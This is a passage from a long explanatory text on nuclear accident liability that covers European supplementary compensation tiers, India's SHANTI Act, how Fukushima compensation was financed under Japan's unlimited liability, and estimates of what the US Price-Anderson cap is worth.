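The longer period for injury claims has led governments to underwrite nuclear risk again. British insurers will not fully cover claims made between ten and thirty years after an accident, so the government sells operators an indemnity for them. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2026), a summary of a letter to Parliament, reports that operators have taken up €960 million of this cover in 2026. Operators pay for the indemnity, while American weapons contractors get theirs free, but the taxpayer still carries a risk that insurers refused.

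### Three tiers of money

The Brussels Supplementary Convention adds public money to what the operator owes under Paris. Suppose an accident at a French reactor causes €10 billion of damage in countries that belong to both treaties. Victims are paid in this order:

1. The operator's insurance or other security provides the first €700 million, which is the French cap.
2. The French government provides the next €500 million, which brings the total to €1.2 billion.
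3. All the member governments together provide another €300 million.

The total is €1.5 billion, so victims recover about 15 cents for each euro of damage unless France votes to pay more.

A formula in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention on Third Party Liability* divides the third contribution among the members. Each member's share is based 35 per cent on the size of its economy and 65 per cent on its nuclear capacity. A country with a tenth of the members' combined economic output and no reactors would pay €10.5 million toward the €300 million. With half of the members' nuclear capacity as well, it would pay €108 million. Governments that create more of the risk therefore pay more, but Denmark and Norway, which have no nuclear power plants, have also agreed to help pay for their neighbours' accidents.

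A government can make its operators pay for the second tier as well. Britain is raising its cap by €100 million a year until it reaches €1.2 billion in 2027. After that, the operator would pay the first €1.2 billion of compensation for an accident at a large British reactor, and the British taxpayer would pay only a share of the last €300 million. The total available to victims would still be €1.5 billion. Raising the operator's cap increases compensation only once the cap exceeds the amount the government had already promised.

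Some countries do promise more. The Netherlands caps its operators at €1.2 billion but offers public money up to a total of €3.2 billion.

### The 1997 supplementary fund

The Brussels fund is open only to members of the Paris Convention. After Chernobyl, governments wanted an arrangement that could also include Vienna members and countries such as the United States that had their own nuclear liability laws, so in 1997 they adopted the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage. The country where the reactor stands must make at least 300 million SDR available, although new members could start with less. If the damage exceeds that amount, the other members contribute to a joint fund, mostly in proportion to their nuclear capacity. Half of the fund is reserved for victims outside the country where the reactor stands.

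The fund is small, at 117.9 million SDR (about $160 million) in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's list. It would add nearly two-fifths to the 300 million SDR available for an accident in India, and about 1 per cent to the $16.3 billion cap for an accident at a large American reactor.

Members may care more about the rules on lawsuits. Britain joined on January 1, 2026, although it already belonged to the Paris and Brussels conventions. *Nuclear Third Party Liability for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2026), the UK government's call for evidence on small reactors, gives channelling as an important reason for joining. Where no treaty applies, victims may sue in their own courts, which exposes suppliers and investors. The document also describes caps as a way to encourage investment and asks whether small reactors should have lower ones. If Britain chose a lower cap, the taxpayer would have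 to cover the difference.

### Chernobyl and the victims outside the treaties

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. Farmers had to throw away milk and vegetables, and the British government restricted the sale of sheep from contaminated hills for years. The Soviet Union had joined neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, so foreign victims had no claim under either treaty, and the Soviet government paid them nothing. Several governments compensated some of their own farmers, so the loss fell on victims and taxpayers in countries that had no say in how the Soviet Union ran its reactors and used none of the electricity.

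Soviet membership in the Vienna Convention would have helped the countries west of Chernobyl very little. The Soviet Union could have capped its operator's liability as low as $5 million in gold value, for damage that ran to many billions. Most of those countries belonged to the Paris Convention or to neither, and each treaty was designed for its own members. The early Paris text covered damage in non-member countries only if the law of the operator's country provided for it.

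In 1988 governments adopted a Joint Protocol that links the Paris and Vienna conventions. If both countries have joined it, a victim in a Paris country can claim after an accident in a Vienna country, and vice versa. Ukraine has joined both the Vienna convention and the protocol, so a German household could claim after another accident there, but it would share 150 million SDR (about $200 million) with all the other claimants.

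The revised Paris Convention went further and covered victims in countries without nuclear installations, even if those countries had joined no nuclear liability convention. The governments reasoned that such countries "do not create any nuclear risks themselves" and that their people need protection. Victims in a non-member country with reactors are normally covered only if that country offers equivalent benefits. This is very close to Fletcher's reasoning about reciprocal risk, with countries in place of individuals. The commentary doesn't cite Fletcher, and he would let a victim recover from a nearby reactor even if the victim's own country had reactors. But the commentary shows that officials drafting a liability treaty thought it mattered whether a risk was reciprocal.

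The new protection is incomplete. Luxembourg borders France, has no reactors, and never ratified the Paris or Brussels conventions. After an accident in France, its residents could claim from the operator's €700 million, but not from the €800 million of public money above it, which Brussels members reserve for victims within their own system.

Russia is a larger gap in coverage. The agency's list, whose entry for Russia was last updated in 2014, shows it as a member of the Vienna Convention but not of the Joint Protocol. Finland belongs to the Paris Convention, so a Finnish family harmed by a Russian reactor would probably have no claim under either treaty. Russian law sets no cap on the operator's liability, but the only financial security it recommends is the $5 million set in 1963. Some of the people most exposed to a foreign reactor would therefore depend on Russia's willingness to pay.

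### India's attempt to hold suppliers liable

India is the closest thing to a test of whether private investment in reactors requires liability caps and protection for suppliers. Its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 capped the operator's liability but left suppliers exposed. In December 2025 Parliament replaced it with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act, which removed that exposure.

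The 2010 law was partly a response to Bhopal, where a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, which later settled all claims for $470 million. Many Indians thought the settlement was far too small and did not want another foreign company to pay so little for a disaster. Parliament therefore gave operators that had compensated victims a right of recourse, which the Paris Convention does not allow, against suppliers whose defective equipment or materials had caused the accident.

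*The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill* (Toppo, 2025) compares the two laws for PRS Legislative Research, an independent group in New Delhi. A crore is ten million, so 1,500 crore rupees is 15 billion rupees, or about $170 million at 90 rupees to the dollar.

| | 2010 law | SHANTI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may run a power reactor | government entities and companies | also private Indian companies and joint ventures |
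| Operator's cap | 1,500 crore rupees for reactors of 10 thermal megawatts or more | 100 crore to 3,000 crore rupees, depending on capacity |
| Ceiling on compensation | 300 million SDR | 300 million SDR |
| Between the cap and the ceiling | central government pays | central government pays |
| Recourse against suppliers | by contract, for defective supply, or for deliberate harm | by contract or for deliberate harm |
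| Victims abroad | not covered | covered on certain conditions |

The operator's cap for the largest reactors has doubled to about $330 million. But the ceiling on combined compensation from the operator and the government is still 300 million SDR, about $410 million, so victims of an accident at one of these reactors cannot expect any more money in total. The change only reduces the government's share of a full payment from about 60 per cent to about 20 per cent. For a reactor in the lowest category, with a cap of about $11 million, the government pays about 97 per cent of a full payment. Similarly, federal money can make up 87 per cent of the total for small reactors in the United States.

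Ministers argued that public money alone could not get India to its target of 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, more than ten times what it had. They also argued that a company that wants to build a small reactor should not have to insure it like a large one, and that victims lose nothing because the government covers the difference. They could also point to the 1997 convention, which India ratified in 2016. It permits recourse on the same two grounds as the Paris Convention, and neither covers defective supply.

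Opposition members of Parliament replied that the Act lets suppliers profit from reactors without taking responsibility for defects in them. They also criticized the ceiling, which had not changed in fifteen years. The reported damage from Fukushima was over two hundred times the ceiling. The governing Bharatiya Janata Party, which removed the supplier liability provision, had pressed for supplier liability in 2010 while in opposition.

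The critics are right that victims of a very large accident would recover almost nothing under the guaranteed amounts, but restoring recourse would not change that. Recourse only lets an operator recover from suppliers what it has already paid, so it changes who bears the first few hundred million dollars and adds nothing to the fund. By giving up recourse, India removed a reason for suppliers to be careful. An operator with enough bargaining power may still restore some of that incentive by demanding a recourse clause when it buys a reactor.

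Experience under the 2010 law gives the government's case some support. American and French companies negotiated for years over large sites in India without signing a final contract to build a reactor, and American suppliers in particular complained about liability. Yet recourse could cost them no more than the operator had paid, at most about $170 million, a small fraction of the price of a large reactor. They may have worried more about the precedent, or about lawsuits outside the Act. High costs were another obstacle. Russia's state nuclear company kept building reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, so recourse did not keep every foreign supplier away, though a state-owned company can accept risks that private shareholders would refuse.

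The new law's effects are not yet clear. On July 23, 2026, the government told Parliament that it had granted no private licences and would consider applications only after issuing the rules, according to Webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026). It published draft rules in August, and The Pioneer's *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators* (2026) describes the main terms. Operators would need insurance, other financial security or both until they had removed all spent fuel from the storage pool. Experts would review the caps every five years. A foreign reactor design would need approval from the regulator in its country of origin, and a reactor of that design would already have to be running abroad.

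Mehta (2026), in *US Nuclear Industry Readies Detailed Submission On India's SHANTI Rules*, reported that American nuclear companies had prepared a joint response to the drafts and that liability was still among its subjects. If they and Indian companies do invest, it will be hard to know how much the change in liability contributed, because Parliament opened the industry to private owners in the same Act that protected suppliers and lowered the cap for small reactors. Before 2025, no private company could own an Indian nuclear plant.

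### Countries without a cap

Germany, Switzerland, Austria and Japan have chosen not to cap the operator's liability. Sweden and Finland have no cap for damage at home but keep limits for some damage abroad. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists many other countries as "unlimited" only because they have never passed a law on the subject, and most of these have no reactors.

Under the Paris Convention, a government that sets no cap on liability must still fix the amount of insurance or other security that operators carry. Germany requires €2.5 billion for a nuclear power plant. Its utilities promised most of this to one another instead of buying insurance, much as American owners do with their retrospective premiums. Switzerland requires €1.2 billion. Above those amounts, victims can pursue the company's own assets, but only until it is bankrupt.

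Germany abolished its cap in 1985, and private utilities kept running reactors there until 2023. This suggests that the companies that told Congress in 1956 they would have to leave the field without a limit on liability were describing their own situation, not that of every company in the industry. But German utilities had ordered all their reactors before the change. A company that has already paid for a plant has strong reasons to keep running it, so the German case is much better evidence about operating reactors than about building them.

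Germany removed the cap on the operator's liability but kept the operator exclusively liable, which protects suppliers. India did the reverse in 2010, capping the operator's liability but exposing suppliers to claims. Private companies continued to operate reactors in Germany, but private foreign suppliers stayed out of India. This suggests that exclusive liability may matter more to the industry than the cap, though the evidence is weak because it comes from only two countries, which differ in many other ways. Of the countries without a cap, only Japan has had a major accident that tested what unlimited liability is worth in practice.

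## Unlimited liability in Japan and who paid after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan's Pacific coast sent a tsunami over the seawall of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water knocked out power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owed compensation with no upper limit. Fifteen years later, TEPCO is still in business and paying claims, almost entirely with money the government has advanced.

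### The law before the accident

Japan's *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961) has the same two purposes as the American and European rules. It makes the operator strictly and exclusively liable, with much the same limits on recourse as the Paris Convention. The Act does not cap what the operator of a Japanese power plant owes, although it allows a cap for foreign nuclear ships that visit Japanese waters.

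Each operator had to provide security of ¥120 billion per site. According to World Nuclear News' *Japan revises nuclear liability laws*, the requirement had doubled at the start of 2010, from ¥60 billion. Most operators met it with private insurance and a government indemnity, for which they paid a fee. The indemnity covered causes that private insurers excluded, including earthquakes and tsunamis, so even the first ¥120 billion for Fukushima came from the government.

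When the damage exceeded the security, the government had to give the operator whatever aid it needed to pay compensation, but only if the government "deems it necessary" and within limits set by the Diet, Japan's parliament. This promise was firmer than Price-Anderson's, but it left the amount and terms open until after an accident.

Under the Act, an operator owed nothing if the cause was an insurrection or "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character", the same words as in the 1963 Vienna Convention. Burns and Vásquez-Maignan (2012), in *TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi accident*, include a diagram of the Japanese system in which the operator compensates victims of an ordinary accident. After an exceptional disaster, victims instead receive government "measures", whose value the Act does not specify.

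### Why TEPCO did not get the exemption

The earthquake was the strongest ever recorded in Japan, so TEPCO had an arguable case for the exemption. The government rejected it within weeks. In May 2011 Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, told a parliamentary committee that TEPCO's liability would not be capped and that the exemption should not apply. His reason was that a disaster of that scale had happened before and the risk was known (Insurance Journal, 2011). Geologists had found deposits from a tsunami in 869 that flooded the plain north of the plant.

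Edano's interpretation was reasonable, but the government also had a financial interest in it. If the exemption had applied, the government would have had to provide relief for the victims, with no company to repay it. TEPCO was poorly placed to contest the interpretation because it needed public money to survive. *Fukushima* (Vásquez-Maignan, 2012) reports that TEPCO assumed liability soon after the accident.

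According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, TEPCO had paid about ¥1.33 trillion in claims by late October 2012, eleven times the financial security it was required to hold. That was about $17 billion at the exchange rate of the time, slightly more than the current US liability cap for an accident at one reactor.

### How the government advances the money

TEPCO could not have raised such sums by itself. In August 2011 the Diet passed Japan's *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011), which created a public body to finance the compensation. This body later took on supervision of the plant's dismantling as well, and its English initials are now NDF. The money moves in four steps:

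1. The government gives the NDF special bonds, at present up to ¥15.4 trillion, which the NDF can cash whenever it needs money.
2. When TEPCO needs money for claims, the NDF cashes some of the bonds and passes the proceeds to TEPCO. The government finds the cash by borrowing from banks for a year at a time.
3. TEPCO pays the claimants.
4. Every Japanese nuclear operator pays the NDF a yearly general contribution, and TEPCO pays a special contribution on top. The NDF hands its profits to the treasury until the government has recovered its advances.

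The NDF also bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares in 2012. It holds more than half the votes and could raise that to more than two-thirds, according to NDF and TEPCO's *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), the recovery plan that ministers approved in January. TEPCO is therefore a listed company under state control.

The advances are much easier on TEPCO than a loan, because it pays no interest and has no fixed repayment schedule. The NDF sets the special contribution each year, aiming for "as much financial burden as possible", in the words of TEPCO's *Application for the Amendment of the Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026). In practice the contribution follows TEPCO's profits. It was zero for the 2022 fiscal year, when high fuel prices caused a loss, then ¥230 billion for 2023 and ¥40 billion for 2025.

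The general contributions total ¥194.6 billion a year, of which TEPCO pays ¥67.5 billion and the other operators pay ¥127.1 billion. For 2025, the other operators paid more toward the accident than TEPCO did, even counting TEPCO's special contribution. American reactor owners have a similar duty to pay for one another's accidents, but they knew about it in advance, whereas Japan imposed it after the accident on companies whose reactors had not failed.

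Those companies can pass much of the cost to their customers. Since 2020 the government has also been collecting part of the money, about ¥2.4 trillion over 40 years, through charges for using power lines. It argued that earlier customers should have paid into a compensation fund but had not. As a result, households that buy electricity from companies with no reactors are also helping to pay for Fukushima.

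### The bill so far

Japan's Board of Audit, which checks the government's accounts, reported new totals to the cabinet on November 5, 2026. *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the figures. At 150 yen to the dollar, ¥1 trillion is about $6.7 billion.

By the end of March 2026 TEPCO had paid ¥11.68 trillion in compensation. About ¥7.94 trillion went to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and ¥3.74 trillion reimbursed national and local government for decontaminating land and storing the soil. The government had advanced ¥11.5 trillion, or 98 per cent of that total. The treasury has recovered about ¥3.58 trillion of the advance, leaving ¥7.92 trillion outstanding.

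TEPCO now expects to pay ¥13.76 trillion, excluding the cost of dismantling the plant. Its estimate was ¥12.32 trillion in August 2021, and the auditors expect the figure to keep rising. The government has planned for ¥15.4 trillion. The auditors put the dismantling cost at ¥5.83 trillion or more, while a government committee estimated ¥8 trillion in 2016. If the government's plan and the committee's estimate are both right, the accident will cost ¥23.4 trillion, or about $156 billion. Nobody can estimate the dismantling cost with much confidence, because TEPCO has removed only small samples of the melted fuel and expects preparations for large-scale removal to take another 12 to 15 years.

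The auditors also calculated when the government would recover the full ¥15.4 trillion, part of which is supposed to come from selling the NDF's TEPCO shares at a profit. In the table, the amount for other operators and state funds is the total minus TEPCO's contributions and the share profit.

| | TEPCO meets its targets | Special contribution and share price stay at 2025 levels |
|---|---|---|
| TEPCO's special contribution | ¥50 billion a year to 2032, then ¥100 billion | ¥40 billion a year |
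| Profit on the NDF's shares | ¥4 trillion | ¥1.05 trillion |
| TEPCO's total contributions | ¥5.1 trillion | ¥5.6 trillion |
| Other operators, and state funds for soil storage | about ¥6.3 trillion | about ¥8.7 trillion |
| Year of full recovery | 2050 | 2065 |

TEPCO's contributions come to little more than a third of the total in either case. The more favourable case also looks unlikely, because it assumes that the NDF can sell its shares for ¥1,500 each, and they averaged ¥615 in the 2025 fiscal year. According to the recovery plan, TEPCO would need an estimated market value of ¥7.5 trillion and a yearly profit of around ¥450 billion, and there is no visible path to that result.

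None of these figures includes interest, which taxpayers cover. Interest cost almost nothing while Japanese rates were at zero, and the government paid only ¥50.8 billion in the fifteen fiscal years to March 2026. The auditors calculate that interest would come to ¥101.9 billion a year at the average rate for March 2026. TEPCO's two contributions for 2025 totaled ¥107.5 billion, so taxpayers may soon spend about as much on interest as TEPCO pays back.

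### What the courts decided

Because TEPCO was strictly liable, the lawsuits against it were mostly about how much it owed. In December 2022, after evacuees won final judgments in several group lawsuits, a government panel widened its compensation guidelines for mental suffering. TEPCO estimated that it would pay another ¥385 billion to 1.48 million people as a result, and it had paid about 90% of that amount by March 2026.

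Thousands of evacuees also sued the government, and in these suits they did have to show fault. They argued that regulators should have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant after an official earthquake assessment in 2002 pointed to the danger of a large tsunami. Lower courts split, and in June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for the government three to one. The majority reasoned that a seawall designed from the 2002 assessment would probably not have stopped the real tsunami, which was much larger, so an order from the regulators would not have prevented the accident.

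Lower courts have followed that ruling. In August 2026, 176 evacuees who had moved to Hokkaido settled with TEPCO and dropped their claims against the government. Their leader called the settlement "far from enough" and said they could not endure any more exhaustion, according to *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026), a Japan Times report reprinted by nuclear-news. Other cases continue. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that courts have again ordered TEPCO to pay, after an October 16 ruling by the Sendai High Court. More than 22,600 people were still living away from their homes in May 2026.

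About 3,800 people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. The Tokyo District Court dismissed the case in 2016 because only the operator can be liable.

TEPCO's shareholders sued its former directors for damages, which would have gone to the company, not directly to the victims. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about ¥13.3 trillion, finding that they had ignored credible warnings and put off protective work. No individual could pay more than a tiny fraction of that. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025. It found that the executives' reasons to expect such a tsunami had been too weak to justify shutting down the reactors. The shareholders' lawyers said they would appeal.

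The High Court's finding is compatible with Edano's statement in 2011 that the risk was known, although the two seem at odds. The exemption depended on how exceptional the disaster was, while the directors' liability depended on what they should have done with the information they had. TEPCO must pay without limit for the accident, but as things stand, neither its directors nor its regulators owe damages.

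### Did the missing cap make a difference?

One could argue that unlimited liability made no difference. TEPCO could not pay, so the government did, much as it might have done above a cap. A large part of the repayment comes from other utilities, electricity customers and taxpayers. The government could have let TEPCO go bankrupt, but bondholders had a legal right to be paid before accident victims, who might have been left with very little. The rescue avoided this, and also spared the bondholders and banks the losses that lenders to a failed company normally suffer.

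TEPCO's shareholders lost money and control of their company after the accident. Their shares, which had traded above ¥2,000, lost value, they have received no dividends since, and the government took control. Some of this would have happened under a cap too, because TEPCO lost the plant, had to dismantle it and had to close its other reactors for years. TEPCO's yearly target of ¥500 billion for compensation and dismantling also overstates the effect of unlimited liability, because about ¥300 billion of it is for dismantling, which the owner would owe with or without a cap. The cost of unlimited liability to TEPCO is closer to the other ¥200 billion a year.

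If Japan had capped liability at the compulsory security, TEPCO would have owed a one-time ¥120 billion. Instead, it will contribute more than ¥5 trillion (about $34 billion) over several decades, roughly twice the American cap. The real burden is smaller than that total because TEPCO pays late and without interest.

Victims probably gained more than taxpayers did from the lack of a cap on TEPCO's liability. When courts and the government panel recognised new losses, TEPCO had to compensate them, and nobody else's compensation shrank. TEPCO has also paid about ¥90 billion to businesses hurt by foreign import bans after it began releasing treated water from the plant into the sea in 2023. With a fixed fund, each new group of claimants would have reduced everyone's share or had to ask the Diet for help.

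After Fukushima, the electricity industry asked for a cap, with the government responsible for damages above it, according to the industry association JAIF. A government committee considered whether unlimited liability was suitable for private companies. JAIF reported that its members agreed all victims must receive full compensation, but many found it hard to define how far the operator's liability should go. In 2018 the Diet kept both unlimited liability and the ¥120 billion security, which is less than 1 per cent of what TEPCO now expects to pay. Utilities have restarted more than a dozen reactors on these terms, but, as in Germany, they had already built these plants.

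How much of the bill TEPCO eventually pays depends on its future profits, which it may soon share with new owners. It is considering a holding company for its non-nuclear businesses in which outside companies could own more than half, according to Jiji Press's *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026). It is in talks with five potential partners, and the government might receive a special share with a veto over major decisions such as asset sales. New investors could make the businesses more profitable, but they would also expect a return on their money. TEPCO needs the extra profit because its yearly payments for Fukushima averaged only ¥427 billion from 2017 to 2024. The recovery plan requires any partnership to keep funding the Fukushima work and to make full repayment of the public money more likely, but the terms are still under negotiation.

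## What the cap is worth and what it does to safety

A cap would have saved TEPCO several trillion yen, but most reactor owners will never have an accident like TEPCO's, so a cap's average annual value to them is far lower. Since 1990, economists have estimated this value for American reactors at anywhere from about $3,000 to $60 million per reactor per year. The value also matters for safety, because an operator has no financial reason to prevent damage it will never have to pay for.

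### How to value a cap

The yearly value of a cap is

value = accidents per reactor-year × average loss above the cap per accident,

where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, and an accident that stays below the cap counts as zero. Suppose the only possible accident costs $100 billion and happens once in 100,000 reactor-years. The loss above the American cap of $16.3 billion is $83.7 billion, so the cap is worth $837,000 per reactor-year.

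Real accidents come in many sizes, and large ones are rarer than small ones. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that accidents causing more than $1 billion of damage outside the plant happen once in 10,000 reactor-years, and that their sizes follow a power law. The fraction of these accidents that cost more than *x* billion dollars is then 1 ÷ *x*^α. The number α, called the tail exponent, describes how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, an accident twice as large is half as likely, and if α is higher, the likelihood falls faster. For a cap of *C* billion dollars, the value per reactor-year is

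(1 ÷ 10,000) × *C*^(1 − α) ÷ (α − 1) billion dollars,

provided that α is greater than 1.

| Tail exponent | Value of a $16.3 billion cap, no limit on damage | Value if damage can never exceed $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $50,000 | $43,000 |
| 1.1 | $756,000 | $255,000 |
| 1 | no finite value | $412,000 |
| 0.65 | no finite value | $2.4 million |

Accidents above $1 billion are equally frequent in every row, and the rows differ only in the share of them that are very large. With an exponent of 1.5, damage exceeds the cap in about 1.5 per cent of these accidents, by $33 billion on average. With an exponent of 1.1, it exceeds the cap in 4.6 per cent, by $163 billion on average. The cap relieves the industry of liability for about a sixth of the expected damage in the first case and more than two-thirds in the second.

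At an exponent of 1, damage between $100 billion and $1 trillion adds about $230,000 to the yearly value. Each further tenfold step adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. An actual accident can cause only finite damage, because only so much property and so many people are within reach of a reactor. But the average then depends mostly on the largest accident the estimator assumes is possible, and nobody knows how large an accident could be.

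Accident records point toward the bottom of the table. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) examines 125 nuclear plant incidents that each cost more than $10 million and finds an exponent of around 0.65 plausible, although the data are few and the fit is unstable. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) gives an exponent of 0.4 for property damage and concludes that the largest accidents were outliers even relative to that distribution.

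These figures probably overstate the problem for liability law. They include the cost of the wrecked plant, which the owner bears anyway, and they combine reactors of very different designs. An exponent for offsite damage from American plants could be higher, but too few accidents have caused such damage to estimate one.

Engineers' safety analyses of reactor designs produce much more reassuring numbers than the accident record. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares the two using a model in which an accident advances in steps and does more damage at each one. The model matches a standard safety analysis when each step has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another and the damage grows by 5 per cent each time. That corresponds to an exponent of about 2.2, while the accident record gives an exponent of 1 or less. At 2.2, the cap in the illustration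 would be worth only about $3,400 per reactor-year. Safety analyses can include only the sequences of failures that engineers have thought of, which may explain part of the difference.

### Estimates from insurance premiums

Severe accidents are too rare for their risk to be estimated by counting them, so Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used the price of insurance. An owner in the mid-1980s paid an average of $400,000 a year for $160 million of cover. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that insurers expected to pay out 70 per cent of this, or $280,000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had estimated that the worst accident would cause $10 billion of property damage and had a probability of 8 in 10 million per reactor-year. Dubin and Rothwell fitted a smooth curve to both estimates and used it to calculate the average loss above the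 cap. The result was $60 million per reactor-year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

*Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit: Comment* (Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 1998) found that these figures were four to ten times too high. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the insurance covered only accidents costing $160 million or less, but it paid the first $160 million of any accident, however large. By assigning the whole premium to small accidents, they overestimated how often accidents happen. *Capping Environmental Liability* (Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 2000) gave the corrected values as $13.3 million before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

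Even the corrected values are hard to reconcile with the premiums. If insurers expect to pay out $280,000 a year, they expect at most one full payment of $160 million every 571 reactor-years. If each such accident cost $10 billion, the loss above a $560 million cap would average about $16.5 million a year. An estimate of $13.3 million therefore implies that most accidents large enough to exhaust the insurance would be close to the worst case, which the commission expected less than once in a million reactor-years.

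*The Economics of Nuclear Power*, a doctoral dissertation (Horst 2006), found that the reason was a factor both earlier papers had left out of the formula for the curve. With the factor restored, the same method gave only $33,000 per reactor-year before 1988 and $3,000 after. But the corrected curve also implied a 6.8 per cent chance per reactor-year of an accident that did at least $1 million of damage outside the plant. A hundred reactors would then have about seven such accidents a year, which is absurd.

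Horst therefore changed the model to count expected refunds separately, because insurers returned 70 per cent of an owner's premium after ten years without losses. He also set the probability of an accident at 0.057 per cent, close to the lowest value the premiums allowed. The estimated value of the old cap rose to $239,000, and that of the higher cap stayed at $3,000. He then raised the worst case from $10 billion to $500 billion, a figure he admits was arbitrary, without changing its probability. That change alone raised the estimate for the old cap to $5.1 million and the estimate for the higher cap about a thousandfold, to $3.2 million.

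In another version of Horst's model, the fitted curve had a tail exponent of 0.70. The result was finite only because he assumed that no accident could cost more than $500 billion.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes also applied their method to a reactor in Ontario, where Canadian law then capped liability at C$75 million. They combined five possible costs for the worst accident, from C$1 billion to C$100 billion, with two probabilities, and valued the cap at between C$0.67 million and C$208 million per reactor-year in 1995 dollars. These figures probably contain the error that Horst found, because in one case a C$10 billion accident with a one-in-a-million chance adds only C$10,000 a year to expected damage, but the total is listed as C$10.4 million. Even with these high figures, Heyes and Liston-Heyes pointed out that the damage above the cap usually came to less than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, compared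 with 3.5 cents of harm to others from existing coal plants with scrubbers.

Heyes soon disowned the numbers he had helped produce. Writing in the magazine *Regulation*, Heyes (2002) called both American estimates "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". The method assumes that the insurer knows the true odds of an accident and has priced the policy accordingly. Heyes thinks neither insurers nor economists know those odds. He also reports that Rothwell thought it was time to re-examine the original approach.

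His objection is convincing for accidents far above the insured amount. A premium for the first $160 million can reveal something about how often insurers expect to pay, but the insurer pays the same $160 million whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no reason to find out which is more likely.

### Estimates from accident studies

The Congressional Budget Office (2008) instead based its estimate on federal studies of reactor accidents, taking probabilities from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia and damage from a study of the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. Unlike the premium-based models, its estimate put a value on deaths ($5 million each) and injuries ($2.5 million each). The office concluded that the cap, then about $10 billion, was worth about $600,000 per reactor-year, or less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Even $6 million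 a year would add only 1 per cent to that cost.

But the office's figures are inconsistent. It expected a $500 billion accident three times in 100 million years, which averages $15,000 a year, not $600,000. An average of $600,000 would require one such accident about every 830,000 years. The office described its figure as a test of how much the cap could matter rather than a precise estimate. Its conclusion may still hold for that purpose, but only if the worst accidents are as rare as engineers believe.

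| Source | Evidence | Price year | Under the $560 million cap | Under the higher cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | premiums, $10 billion worst case | about 1985 | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | the same, with insurance terms corrected | about 1985 | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Horst, formula corrected | the same | 1985 | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, revised model | premiums and refunds, $10 billion worst case | 1985 | $239,000 | $3,000 |
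| Horst, revised model | premiums and refunds, $500 billion worst case | 1985 | $5.1 million | $3.2 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | accident studies, $500 billion accident | 2006 | not estimated | $600,000 |

All amounts in the table are per reactor-year. The higher cap was about $7 billion in the premium-based estimates and $10 billion in the budget office's. Inflation explains little of the spread, because consumer prices did not quite double between 1985 and 2006. The two mistakes explain most of the differences among the first three rows, and the size of the worst accident explains most of the rest.

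Critics of nuclear power often cite higher figures. *Nuclear Power: Still Not Viable without Subsidies* (Koplow 2011), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, puts the cap's value between 0.1 and 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the upper figure comes to nearly $200 million per reactor each year. That figure is based on a 2002 article by Heyes, who wrote that his work with Liston-Heyes suggested perhaps 2 to 3 cents. But their estimate was $2.3 million per reactor-year, or about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the upper end of Koplow's range has very little support.

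Koplow reasonably asks why the industry has fought for the cap for half a century if it is worth so little. Part of the answer may be that companies still fear a single ruinous accident far more than its average cost, as they did in the 1950s. Heyes and Liston-Heyes quote a vice-president of New Brunswick Power who said in 1994 that the Canadian cap had been a "prerequisite" for building its reactor. He had an interest in keeping the cap, but he may have been right.

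### Whether anyone has paid a subsidy

Rothwell, whose paper with Dubin had given the largest estimate, defended the Act in *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?* (2002), concluding that there had been "no direct subsidy" of the industry through Price-Anderson. The pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights quotes this conclusion in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*. The government had not paid for any damage above the cap, because no accident had reached it.

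Heyes answered this kind of argument by pointing out that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. A company that need not insure against large losses likewise saves money every year, even if the losses never happen.

Rothwell and Heyes are answering different questions. Rothwell is right that the Treasury has not sent reactor owners money under the cap, and Heyes is right that the cap has value before any accident. But calling this value a "subsidy" may be misleading, because the word suggests that taxpayers provide it. Unless Congress votes for relief after an accident, the people living near the reactor provide it by giving up claims they would otherwise have had.

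### What bankruptcy does to the calculation

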